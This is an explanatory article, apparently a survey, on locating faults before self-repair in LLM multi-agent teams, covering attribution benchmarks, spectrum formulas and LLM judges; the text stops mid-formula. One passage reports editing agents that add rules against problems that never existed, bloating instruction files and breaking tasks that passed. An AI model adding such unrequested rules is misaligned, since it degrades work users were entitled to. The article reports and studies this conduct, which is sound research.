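# Locating the Faulty Component Before Self-Repair in Multi-Agent Systems

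## Agent teams that edit themselves

An AI agent is a language model that is given a role, written instructions and tools, such as a search engine or a database, and works through a task over many turns. A multi-agent system, or agent team, divides one job among several agents, which pass their results to each other as messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers build teams partly because a single agent that must do everything runs into conflicts over its instructions, its limited working context and its goals.

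Some of these teams now repair themselves. After a failure, a model reads the trace (the step-by-step record of the run) and rewrites part of the team. To fix the problem, the model first has to find the part that caused it. Software engineers call this search fault localization, while papers about agents more often call it failure attribution. Qi and colleagues see little use in diagnosis or improvement alone, because improvement needs a diagnosis to guide it and a diagnosis changes nothing until someone acts on it.

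An edit can change a component, which is a lasting part of the team that can be altered and tested separately, such as a prompt, a tool, a routing rule, a knowledge file or a link that carries one agent's output to another. *MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) represents a team as a graph M = (V, E, φ), where V is the set of agents, E is the set of directed links between them, and φ gives each agent its role and settings. An agent usually has several components, and one may be faulty while the others are sound. Often none of these components is program code. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers workflows that people assemble from ready-made blocks on the platforms Dify, Coze and n8n. A failure in these workflows may come from a prompt, a block's settings, a dependency between blocks or a tool's interface, so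 repair methods for source code do not directly apply.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop's customer-service team has four agents. A router reads the customer's question and decides where to look, a searcher fetches the policy page, a writer drafts the reply, and a checker approves it or sends it back. The team passes 70 of 100 test questions. Of the 30 failures, 18 happen because a rule in the router's instructions sends the searcher to an archive of outdated policies. The other 12 have scattered causes or can't be fixed by editing the team. In all 30, the visible symptom is a wrong sentence in the writer's draft.

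In one of the 18, a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The rule sends the searcher to the archive, where it finds a page that allows 60 days, although the shop's current limit is 30. The writer puts 60 days in the reply, and the checker approves it because it matches the page.

In everyday speech, any of four different things in this example could be called "the error". The fault is the rule, which existed before the customer wrote and remains after the run. The wrong step is an event in this one run, when the router sends the question to the archive. The symptom is the sentence about 60 days, where a reader first notices that something is off. The failed outcome is that the reply does not give the correct deadline, which the task requires.

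The distinction predates language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Somebody therefore has to judge what the cause is, and people can judge by different rules. A fault that isn't currently causing an error is dormant, and many errors never affect the service. For example, the shop's rule does no harm when nobody asks about returns, or when the old policy happens to agree with the new one.

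In real agent teams, a symptom can appear far from the fault that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, of which 72 ended in a wrong output and 23 in no answer, and found a median of five recorded hops between fault and symptom. The distance also varied with the kind of mistake. In the runs taken from Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases.

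A wrong step does not always end in failure. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. They separately recorded the source of each fault, what the receiving agent saw, the effect on the team's work and the final result. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% had a recorded downstream effect and 80.2% ended in a failed task. The team still succeeded in 1,457 of the runs with a recorded effect, or roughly one in ten. Because the researchers planted these faults, the percentages don't measure how often faults occur in working teams.

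### The repair loop

A self-repairing team executes tasks, detects a failure, diagnoses it, edits a component, tests the result, keeps or discards the edit, and then starts again. The editor is the model or agent that reads the evidence and makes the change, and the evaluator is the test or judge whose score determines whether the edit is kept. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses "diagnosis" for the editor's written account of a failure and "repair" for a task's change from failure to success. An editor may name a cause and then make an edit that repairs no task.

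In the shop, the evaluator marks the headphones reply as wrong and the editor reads the trace. The editor might trace the error back to the routing rule and point the rule at the current policies. If the routing rule was the only problem with the 18 questions, and the edit harms none of the 70 that already pass, the team now passes 88. Or the editor might stop at the incorrect sentence in the reply and blame the writer. It then adds a line to the writer's prompt telling it to double-check every deadline, but the writer checks the 60 days against the same archived page and misses the error.

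Several working systems run a loop of this kind:

- EMMA, by Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EMMA*, finds the step where a failed run went wrong, sorts the failure into one of five classes, makes one small edit to the matching routing memory, agent prompt or stored procedure, and runs the task again.
- MAS-Loop has a model called the Refiner, which reads the trace without seeing the right answer and either patches the team's roles, links or tools or leaves the team alone; the system then re-runs the task.
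- RSIFlow, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSIFlow*, has a supervising agent that diagnoses what is holding a task-solving agent back, picks what to change, and keeps the first valid candidate that scores higher on the same batch of tasks.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) covers more than a dozen other systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

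When a system edits itself without a firm diagnosis, the edit may depend more on the underlying model's tendencies than on the failure. Niu and colleagues saw this when they let the model choose freely among kinds of change. Claude Opus 5 accumulated stored procedures, 18 of them in the case they illustrate, while DeepSeek v3.2 kept adding agents until it had created 114.

The systems also differ in when they keep an edit. RSIFlow keeps one only if it produces a gain. EMMA re-tests each edit but keeps it even if the task fails again, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that useless or harmful entries may stay in memory as a result. Shah and Kathrotia would also have the evaluator check for losses on held-out tasks, which neither the editor nor the selection of edits has used. This is stricter than checking for a better score on the failures that prompted the edit, and it requires more runs.

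### Saving one run or changing the next thousand

A team can also recover from a failure without editing anything, by trying again. *Agent System Operations* (2026) lists both remedies. A system can restore an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, or, when the failure reflects a recurring weakness, it can revise the prompts, tool descriptions or coordination rules that later runs will use. In the shop, a second attempt might fix the headphones reply if the router happens to ignore its rule this time, but the same rule will still apply to the next customer.

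*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants. Giving an unchanged agent three attempts instead of one raised the share of questions it solved by 10.9 percentage points. But the agent stored nothing, so in a new session it was as likely as before to make the same mistakes. The paper's method turns each failure into a small add-on to the model's weights and loads it when a similar task comes along. This raised success from 38.8% to 55.8%. Part of that gain comes from retrying, because the agent learns that it has failed and then attempts the same question again. Add-ons trained only on the easier questions also raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points, which is better evidence that the agent learned something lasting.

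An editor can also make the opposite mistake and respond to an accident with a lasting change. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single failed run mixes random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern or a one-off tool timeout, with defects that will return. Editors that reflect on one run at a time tend to add rules against problems that never existed, and the instruction files grow. Each of these rules also applies to the tasks that the team used to get right, of which there are 70 in the shop. An edit's breakage is the share of those tasks that it turns into failures.

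EMMA therefore has a class for the "execution slip", where the agent knew the method but made a one-time mistake in carrying it out. EMMA puts the correction in the plan for the current task and never in lasting memory. MAS-Loop is harder to classify because it builds a new team for every task. A patch to that team helps only the current run, but the result is also used to train the team-building model and the Refiner, and that training carries over to later tasks.

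### Where fault localization comes from

Programmers debug by first locating the fault and then fixing it, and locating it is costly. Testing and debugging together can account for up to 75% of development costs, according to *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016). The everyday debugging tools, print statements and breakpoints that halt a program for inspection, date from the late 1950s and the 1960s.

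Researchers have tried to automate the search in several ways. Ehud Shapiro's algorithms go through a program's procedures, prompt a person to judge whether each output is right, and identify the first procedure with a wrong output as faulty. Mark Weiser's program slicing reduces a program to the statements that affect a chosen variable. In the early 2000s, Andreas Zeller used delta debugging to compare the internal states of a passing and a failing run and narrow the differences to the smallest set that still produces the failure.

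Another family of methods, spectrum-based localization, runs many tests, records which parts of the program each test used, and ranks the parts by how closely their use goes with failure. One well-known formula, Tarantula, gives a part the suspiciousness score F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that used the part and P is the share of passing tests that did. Suppose that in the shop only the 18 faulty runs opened the archive. The archive lookup then has F = 18/30 = 0.6 and P = 0, so it scores 1. The writer acts in every run, so F and P are both 1 and it scores 0.5, the same as any part whose use is unrelated to failure. This correctly clears the writer, which produced every visible symptom. But the router also acts in every run and scores 0.5, even though it contains the faulty rule. The method can single out that rule only if the record lists it separately from the rest of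 the router.

De Souza and colleagues report that companies rarely use these methods even for ordinary programs, and that researchers mostly tested them on small programs with one fault each.

### Why agent teams are harder

Repeating a test on an agent team may give a different result even when nothing has changed, which is unusual for an ordinary program. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a set of database tasks three times under identical conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero. The share of tasks that came out the same way every time was 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78 to 79% with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. The overall score can hide this variation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of one web agent may reach nearly the same success rate while differing on many individual tasks. So when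 the shop's editor changes a prompt after one of the 12 scattered failures and the question then passes, it might have passed without the change. This would be chance recovery, meaning success on a second try that owes nothing to the diagnosis or the edit.

Messages in ordinary language cause a different problem, because they can remain readable even with half their evidence missing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that a traditional program throws an exception at the point where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, rising to 76.2% where part of a message's content had gone missing. Alarming words can also mislead a diagnosis. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which a poor web search caused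 the task to fail, but the diagnosing model blamed a later file-reading step because the log there contained "Error" and "file not found". Their method applies spectrum-based counting to agent teams by rerunning the failed task several times. A language model must first group matching actions that are worded differently across runs, a step that is hardly needed when the unit is a numbered line of code.

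Agents also influence each other. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes how an agent that receives misleading information may reject, revise or adopt it. An agent can adopt it even when it has enough information to recognize the error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) held the receiving agent's evidence fixed and varied only the message from the agent before it. A wrong message overturned up to 32% of the answers that the receiver otherwise got right, and in 94% of audited cases the receiver moved toward the sender's particular mistake. In such cases, blaming the agent that gave the wrong answer would miss the source of the error, which is the message it received.

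Teams can also succeed despite a fault. When Zhou and colleagues planted message faults, teams with a flat layout still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for teams in a chain and 3.2% for teams in a hierarchy. The flat teams did better mostly because the needed evidence could still arrive by another path. This helps when a team is in use, but it makes diagnosis harder because a run can pass even when one of its components is faulty. If the shop's checker looked up the current policy itself, for example, it would catch the 60 days and send the reply back for correction. The question would then pass even though the routing rule was still wrong.

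## What counts as the cause of a failure

A failed run usually contains several steps that could be called mistakes, so finding the cause requires a rule for choosing among them. Research on agent teams mostly uses a stated definition of cause to identify one decisive step, and attributes the failure to the agent that took it. Two benchmarks define this step differently, so the same failure can be attributed to different agents depending on which definition is used.

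### Two definitions of the decisive step

Who&When, published in 2025, is a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They looked for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still use this definition and give a formula for it. Let τ be a failed run, and let Y equal 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for a run that fails. Write τ[i] for the run that would have followed if the agent at step i had acted correctly and the later steps had unfolded from there. The decisive step is then

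i* = min { i : Y(τ[i]) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*. Several steps can pass this test, in which case the minimum selects the first of them.

TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They define the decisive step by the moment at which the run was lost. Let τ≤t be the run up to and including step t, let C(τ≤t) be the set of feasible ways to continue from there, and let ⊕ join the two parts. The decisive step is

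t* = min { t : Y(τ≤t ⊕ c) = 0 for every c in C(τ≤t) }

or in words, the earliest step after which every continuation fails.

In the shop's headphones run, the router acts at step 1, the searcher at step 2, the writer at step 3 and the checker at step 4. If the router had chosen the current policies, the reply would have been right, so Who&When's decisive step is step 1. TraceElephant's is also step 1 if the searcher looks only where the router sends it and the checker only compares the reply with the page the searcher found. In that case, no later agent could have corrected the reply.

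Just before t*, at least one continuation still led to success, so a different action at t* could have saved the run. That makes t* a correctable step, at least if one successful continuation is enough to count as a correction. Who&When defines i* as the earliest correctable step, so i* can never come later than t*, which is roughly the team's last chance to save the run.

Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier assigned to detect such inventions misses it, so the verifier counts as the cause of the failure. The formula has no term for roles, so the rule has to be part of how "feasible" is interpreted. That word needs some limit anyway, because a language model has a small chance of writing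 almost anything, including the right answer for no good reason. If every lucky recovery counted as feasible, hardly any failure would be inevitable before the last step.

Nobody can observe that all possible continuations of a run fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable only in the sense that its researchers never saw an agent recover from it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of success by resuming a coding agent many times from the same point in a failed run. They declare a point of no return when they are 95% confident that this chance is below 15% there and at every later step.

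### Five hard cases

The following table applies both definitions to five variations on the shop.

| What goes wrong | Who&When | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| The checker misses an error it was responsible for catching | Router | Checker |
| Two errors, each enough to spoil the reply | Nobody, if the second error recurs | Router |
| Two errors that spoil the reply only together | Router | Writer |
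| The searcher stops too early | Searcher | Searcher, or a checker with a duty to object |
| Correcting the router helps in 60% of continuations | Varies from one try to the next | Router, if its original choice never leads to success |

For the first case, suppose the shop tells its checker to look up every deadline in the current policy, and the checker skips the lookup. An editor that follows Who&When would change the routing rule, because the router acted first and correcting it would still have saved the reply. An editor that follows TraceElephant would change the checker's prompt, because the run was recoverable until the checker approved the reply. Either edit might fix the headphones reply. But if only the checker's prompt changes, the router will keep sending questions to the archive, and every answer about returns will depend on the checker. When several repairs seem possible, Liao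 and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, lean toward the step that introduced the error over later steps that passed it on.

In the second case, the customer also asks where to send the headphones, and the writer gives the wrong address. The reply now has the wrong deadline and the wrong address, so correcting only one still leaves it wrong. If the writer repeats its mistake even with the router corrected, no single correction works, and Who&When's formula has no step to return. TraceElephant's formula returns the router's step, because the reply was already bound to fail at that point. That result leaves out the writer's error, although the system would fail on the same question again if an editor repaired only the routing rule.

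Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, instead look for all the smallest sets of messages whose repair makes such a run succeed. If messages u and v both need repair, the answer is the single set {u, v}. If repairing either one is enough, the answer is two sets, {u} and {v}. They tested this on a team of four small language-model agents doing arithmetic, corrupting the messages from one or both of two solvers. In the eight cases that needed both repairs, testing one message at a time found none of the answers, while testing pairs as well found all of them. Each case had only three candidate messages, and the researchers had the correct versions to put back. A working team would have far more candidates and no correct versions to substitute.

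The disagreement is sharper when errors do harm only in combination. Suppose the archived page carries a notice that a newer policy has replaced it, and the writer ignores the notice despite instructions to heed such notices. A better choice by either the router or the writer would have prevented the bad reply. Under Who&When's rule, the cause is the router, because its error came first, while under TraceElephant's it is the writer, because it was the last agent that could have prevented the failure. The missed check in the first case also requires one agent to make an error and another to let it pass.

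*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows why measuring each step separately doesn't settle this. Redoing the router's step while keeping the writer's error makes the failure disappear, so the router seems fully responsible. Redoing the writer's step while keeping the router's error also makes it disappear, so the writer seems fully responsible too, for a total of 200%. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It adds the errors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each changes the outcome. In this case, the failure occurs only when the second error is added, so each error gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In a simulated run where the correct shares were known to add up to 0.91, the method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45. An even split is a fair account of responsibility, but it doesn't help an editor choose between the two repairs.

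In the fourth case, the searcher runs one query, finds nothing and reports that the shop has no policy, and the writer tells the customer to phone. The searcher is at fault under all the definitions, unless the checker was supposed to reject unanswered questions. But the definitions don't settle which of the searcher's steps was decisive. It may have given up because its earlier query was badly worded, so the annotator has to judge whether a good agent would have tried again after a bad query. *DeFA* (2026), a diagnosis method, has a model assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step.

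The 60% case is awkward because both formulas treat the outcome as a plain yes or no. Say that somebody corrects the router, but the searcher then picks the right page in only six tries out of ten. A single retry would make the router's step decisive 60% of the time. Requiring two successes in three retries barely helps, since the chance of passing is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, use a better measure, the net gain of a correction:

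net gain = P(success after the corrected action) − P(success after the original action)

If the corrected action leads to success 60% of the time and the original action never does when retried, the correction gains 60 percentage points. If the original action leads to success half the time, the gain is only 10 points. TraceElephant's definition depends entirely on how often the original action leads to success, because a run that still succeeds half the time isn't lost.

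Both probabilities also depend on which model finishes the run. In one failed household task that Liao and Liang examined, the best correction was to send the agent to the fridge, at step 0 if a small model finished the run and at step 20 if a larger one did. A third model succeeded from every point they tried, with or without a correction. The decisive step of an old failure can therefore change when a team replaces the model behind one of its agents, even though the trace stays the same.

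### The argument for a single culprit

Benchmarks that give each run one correct answer rely on three assumptions: each failure has a cause, the cause is a single step, and a reader can find that step from the trace. If all three hold, it makes sense to score a method by how often it identifies the right step.

The cause of a failure may lie outside every agent's actions, although the first premise is hard to deny in a loose sense. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* searched the text of 58 Who&When runs by a hand-built team. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the label names a different agent as the cause. The crash may not fully explain the failure, since a run could already have been going wrong when the filter stopped it, but a label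 that must name an agent cannot record the crash.

Some tasks are also beyond the team's ability. Shen and colleagues gave a coding agent 150 tasks and eight attempts at each, and it failed 28 of them every time. They consider such failures to have nothing to localize. TraceElephant's formula would still return step 1, because every continuation from there fails, and would therefore blame whichever agent acted first. Other failures may be partly due to chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks from the beginning without changing anything, and the same failure came back in only 68% of reruns.

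The second premise, that the cause is one step, fails for the shop's wrong deadline and wrong address, and also in recorded runs. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In the other five, the problem lay in how two agents interacted. In one run, for example, the lead agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues also found that any one of several corrections could rescue the same run, and they call the search for a single step "often ill-posed".

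A run can also fail gradually. Shen and colleagues define V(t) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is V(t−1) − V(t), and their decisive step is the one with the largest loss. Over a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so each step's share can be measured. They call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. An eroded run still has a decisive step, but more than half of the loss came from other steps. They had four AI judges mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs, and 109 of the judges' 162 marks were on eroded runs.

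Researchers can make the second premise true by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then injects one error, which yields 12,326 failed runs whose cause is known. These runs are useful for testing whether a method can find a single planted error, but they provide no evidence that natural failures have single causes.

The third premise, that the step is discoverable from the trace, has the most evidence against it. Sometimes the trace is incomplete. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably assign responsibility in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, because the logs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make a more general objection. Both benchmarks define the cause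 by what would have happened if a step had gone differently, but a finished transcript records only the actual run, so a reader can't tell a cause from an event that merely accompanied the failure. Many methods nevertheless have a model imagine the corrected run. Liao and colleagues do this openly, and point out that Who&When's human labels also rest on expert judgment.

Shen and colleagues compared such judgments with measured losses. At 66% of the steps that the AI judges marked, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step, and 26 of the 188 were "no mistake". A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better, but there was still no loss at 5 of the 10 steps that the researchers tested. All of these runs came from a single coding agent on tasks that it sometimes solved, so the percentages may be different for teams.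 The judges had also been told to find the first mistake, which need not be the step with the largest loss. An editor that treats the two as the same will often choose the wrong step to edit.

### When experts disagree

If the trace determined what caused the failure, independent experts should mostly agree on the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) tested this with MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs from 121 system configurations. The researchers hired three people with at least five years of experience in AI, after interviewing them and checking their work on sample logs. Each expert read every log, decided whether each step had helped to cause the failure, and wrote down a reason and a better action. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct strategy looks like.

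Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. The experts disagreed, according to In and colleagues, because they had different ideas of how the team of agents should have worked. In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web first and so sees a step that begins by writing code as the mistake. Another finds the code acceptable and looks for the error in a later step.

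Annotators agree much more when they share a rule. Luan and colleagues trained three annotators on worked examples and told them to choose the earliest actionable step that the evidence supported. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of 536 failures. The two studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the agreement comes from the instructions. Even when annotators agree on a step, repairing it may not help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used another rule, the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and its AI annotator placed the origin before Who&When's decisive step in 37 of 88 runs.

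In and colleagues conclude that models are capable enough at diagnosis, and that they did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those accepted only one answer. When models had to name the one correct step, their results were close to guessing. MP-Bench allows for disagreement among experts by accepting several steps. It ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, has each model diagnose the run three times, and ranks the model's answers in the same way. The score, nDCG, gives most weight to the top of the list and is 1 if the model's ranking matches the experts'. On logs from a hand-built team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On the shorter logs from automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. One of the six models, o3-mini, scored only 0.39 on the shorter logs.

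The models clearly find many of the steps that experts find. It is harder to tell how much they improve when several answers count as correct, because a ranking score gives partial credit, unlike exact matching. Guessing also scores higher when more steps are acceptable.

The ranking doesn't settle which change an editor should make if it can make only one, because the most widely recognized mistake comes first, and that mistake may have had little effect on the outcome. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the two GPT-6 judges marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, yet at 30 of the 46 steps that each marked in failed runs, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The ranking also doesn't show how the marked steps relate to each other. Repairing either of two steps might be enough, or both might need repair. The experts did write down a better action for each step, but the MP-Bench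 scores measure only how well a model's answers match theirs, and a match isn't evidence that the action would have made the run succeed.

In the headphones run, three careful experts might well mark the router, the writer and the checker. A model that listed all three would get a high score, but an editor that then chose to change the writer would leave the faulty routing rule in place.

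## Locating the fault by reading the record of a run

After a failure, an editor usually has little besides the trace, so most fault localization methods start there. Some use a language model to assess a single trace. Others count what happened across many runs, train a model on failures with known causes, or follow an error from one agent to the next. They all return an agent and a step, or a ranking of steps, so the editor still has to choose the component. In the shop example, the best possible answer would be "the router, at step 1", which does not name the rule about the archive.

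### Asking a language model

Researchers test most of these methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with the first results. An algorithm built 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with jobs such as browsing the web and reading files, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts took about 84 hours to label the runs. Each was unsure of 15 to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed.

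Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- All-at-once: the model reads the question and the whole trace, then names an agent and a step in one answer.
- Step-by-step: the model sees the trace one step at a time and says whether the newest step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model reads the whole trace and says which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half, and so on until one step is left. A trace of 128 steps takes seven such answers.

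Each procedure can fail in a different way. In the headphones run, a step-by-step judge must rule on the router's choice before seeing the outdated page, when nothing looks wrong. A judge doing binary search may focus on the sentence about 60 days and pick the half of the record with the writer and the checker, which rules out the router.

With GPT-4o as the judge, all-at-once was best at naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct, probably because that takes a view of the whole run. Step-by-step was best at naming the decisive step, with 14.2% correct. Both figures are averages over the two parts of the benchmark, and over trials in which the judge was and wasn't given the right answer to the question. Random guessing would have found 11.6% of the steps on the same average, so the step result was barely better than chance. For the longest traces, all three procedures found almost none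 of the steps.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined the procedures on the Magentic-One runs. They had the all-at-once judge name an agent, then searched only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy only from 7.9% to 12.3%, and it used about 149,000 tokens (word fragments) per diagnosis, compared with 17,000 for all-at-once alone. The verdicts were more useful when added up over all the Magentic-One runs, where every procedure correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. For an editor that wants to make a lasting change, such a tally may be more useful than any one verdict, provided that the judge's mistakes aren't biased toward one agent.

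Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the all-at-once task to Claude Opus 5 without the right answers. It correctly identified the faulty agent in 67.2% of the short traces and the faulty step in 46.4%. In the Magentic-One traces, the figures were 50.0% and 22.4%. Its step accuracy was slightly lower on both sets of traces when it was given the right answers.

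The 2025 ranking of the procedures hasn't held up either. Opus 5 found the faulty step in more of the short traces when it read the whole trace at once than when it read step by step. *DeFA* tested the procedures using three other recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. With each model, binary search found the faulty step most often, in between 31.5% and 37.5% of all 184 runs.

Some of the judges' errors may come from miscounting steps. In the *DeFA* comparison, the all-at-once judges named the exact step in only 15 to 18% of runs, but came within one step of it in 46 to 47%. Bakish and colleagues merged consecutive steps by the same agent into one block, without adding information. Step accuracy on the short traces rose from 20.6% to 48.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Opus 5, which was already good at reading the raw log, gained only 2.4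 points. The large gains from a change of layout suggest that the weaker models often found roughly the right place but gave the wrong step number. Of Sonnet 4's wrong answers on the raw logs, 76% still named the right agent.

### Comparing failing and passing runs

A judge that reads only one failed run has no information about which of the run's oddities also appear in successful runs. Spectrum analysis, the counting method behind the Tarantula formula, uses that information.

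Another widely used formula is Ochiai. Let N be the number of failing runs, f the number of failing runs that used a component, and p the number of passing runs that used it. Then

suspiciousness = f / √(N × (f + p))

Suppose a team fails 10 runs and passes 40. A component used in 8 of the failing runs and 2 of the passing ones scores 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.80. A component used in all 50 runs scores 10 / √(10 × 50) = 0.45, even if it is the faulty one.

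The formula is the geometric mean of two proportions: the share of failures in which the component took part, f / N, and the share of the component's runs that failed, f / (f + p). For the first component both are 0.8. For the second they are 1.0 and 0.2, because it took part in every run, passing or failing. Using both proportions keeps rarely used components from rising to the top of the ranking. A component used in a single failing run and no passing run gets the maximum score of 1 from Tarantula, but only 0.32 from Ochiai.

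FAMAS, the spectrum method by Ge and colleagues, counts actions instead of whole agents. It runs the failed task 20 more times without changing the team. A language model then turns each log into a sequence of triples, each with an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups triples that mean the same thing. In the shop, one triple could be "router, chooses a source, archive selected", which may be missing from some runs even though the router appears in all of them.

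FAMAS scores each triple in the original failed run as follows:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is the arithmetic mean of the two proportions in Ochiai, adjusted for repetition. A run in which the action occurs m times counts as 0.9^(m−1) of a run, which keeps routine actions such as planning from building up high scores. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurred. These two terms keep the score from favoring agents that act often over those that act rarely. α equals 1 plus the logarithm of m to the base 1/0.9. It raises the score of actions that recur within the failed run, since a stuck team often repeats the same bad search.

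α rises steeply with repetition. It is 1 for an action that occurs once and about 7.6 for one that occurs twice, while β and γ together can multiply a score by at most 4. In a long trace, the method will therefore tend to pick an action the team repeated. This seems to suit the long traces from Magentic-One, where FAMAS found the faulty action in 41.4% of runs, compared with 23.8% for the short traces. Over all 184 runs, it found the faulty agent in 57.6% and the faulty action in 29.4%. Plain Ochiai, applied to the same triples, found the action in 21.7%. Tarantula found it in only 2.2%, because it has no successful runs to compare with when every rerun fails. Finding an action is also slightly easier than finding a step, because the same triple can occur at several steps.

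The reruns make FAMAS slow. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and about four hours for a Magentic-One run. FAMAS also needs a way to tell which reruns passed, which usually means knowing the right answer.

A more basic limit is that counting can't separate an action from its consequences if they always occur together. In the headphones question, suppose the router ignores its rule in 5 of the 20 reruns, so that 16 runs fail, including the original, and 5 pass. Choosing the archive, opening the outdated page and writing "60 days" each occur in every failing run and no passing run, so all three score 1 on Ochiai. The checker's approval occurs in all 21 runs and scores 0.87. Counting has narrowed the search a little, but the router's choice still ties with its consequences. If the router obeys its rule every time, all the runs fail and every action that occurs in all of them scores 1.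 Rerunning the same task therefore reveals the least about faults that occur on every attempt, which are the ones most worth a lasting repair. Comparing different tasks, as in the earlier calculation with the shop's 100 questions, would still help.

### Training a model on failures with known causes

If general-purpose models are poor judges, one remedy is to train a model to find the fault. Training takes thousands of labeled failures, and labeling 2,000 at the pace of the Who&When experts would take more than 900 hours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore automated the labeling in *AgenTracer*. They collected runs from six agent systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and made labels in two ways.

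Failed runs were labeled using counterfactual replay. An analyzer model, DeepSeek-R1, gets the trace, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction to the agent's action without giving away the solution, and the system reruns the task from that point. If the run still fails, the analyzer moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the fault.

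Fault injection was used to turn successful runs into labeled failures. A model corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step, and the system continues from there. If the run then fails, the corrupted step becomes the label.

Together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled failures. The injected labels are more certain because the researchers know what they broke, but a planted error may not resemble the errors agents make on their own. The replayed labels come from natural failures, but they depend on luck because the search stops at the first success. If a continuation happens to go well, a harmless early step can be labeled as the fault. The analyzer also knows the solution, so its correction may include a hint that no agent in the team could have had.

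Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each trace the model writes several diagnoses, and each one earns a reward:

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × exp(−d² / 2)

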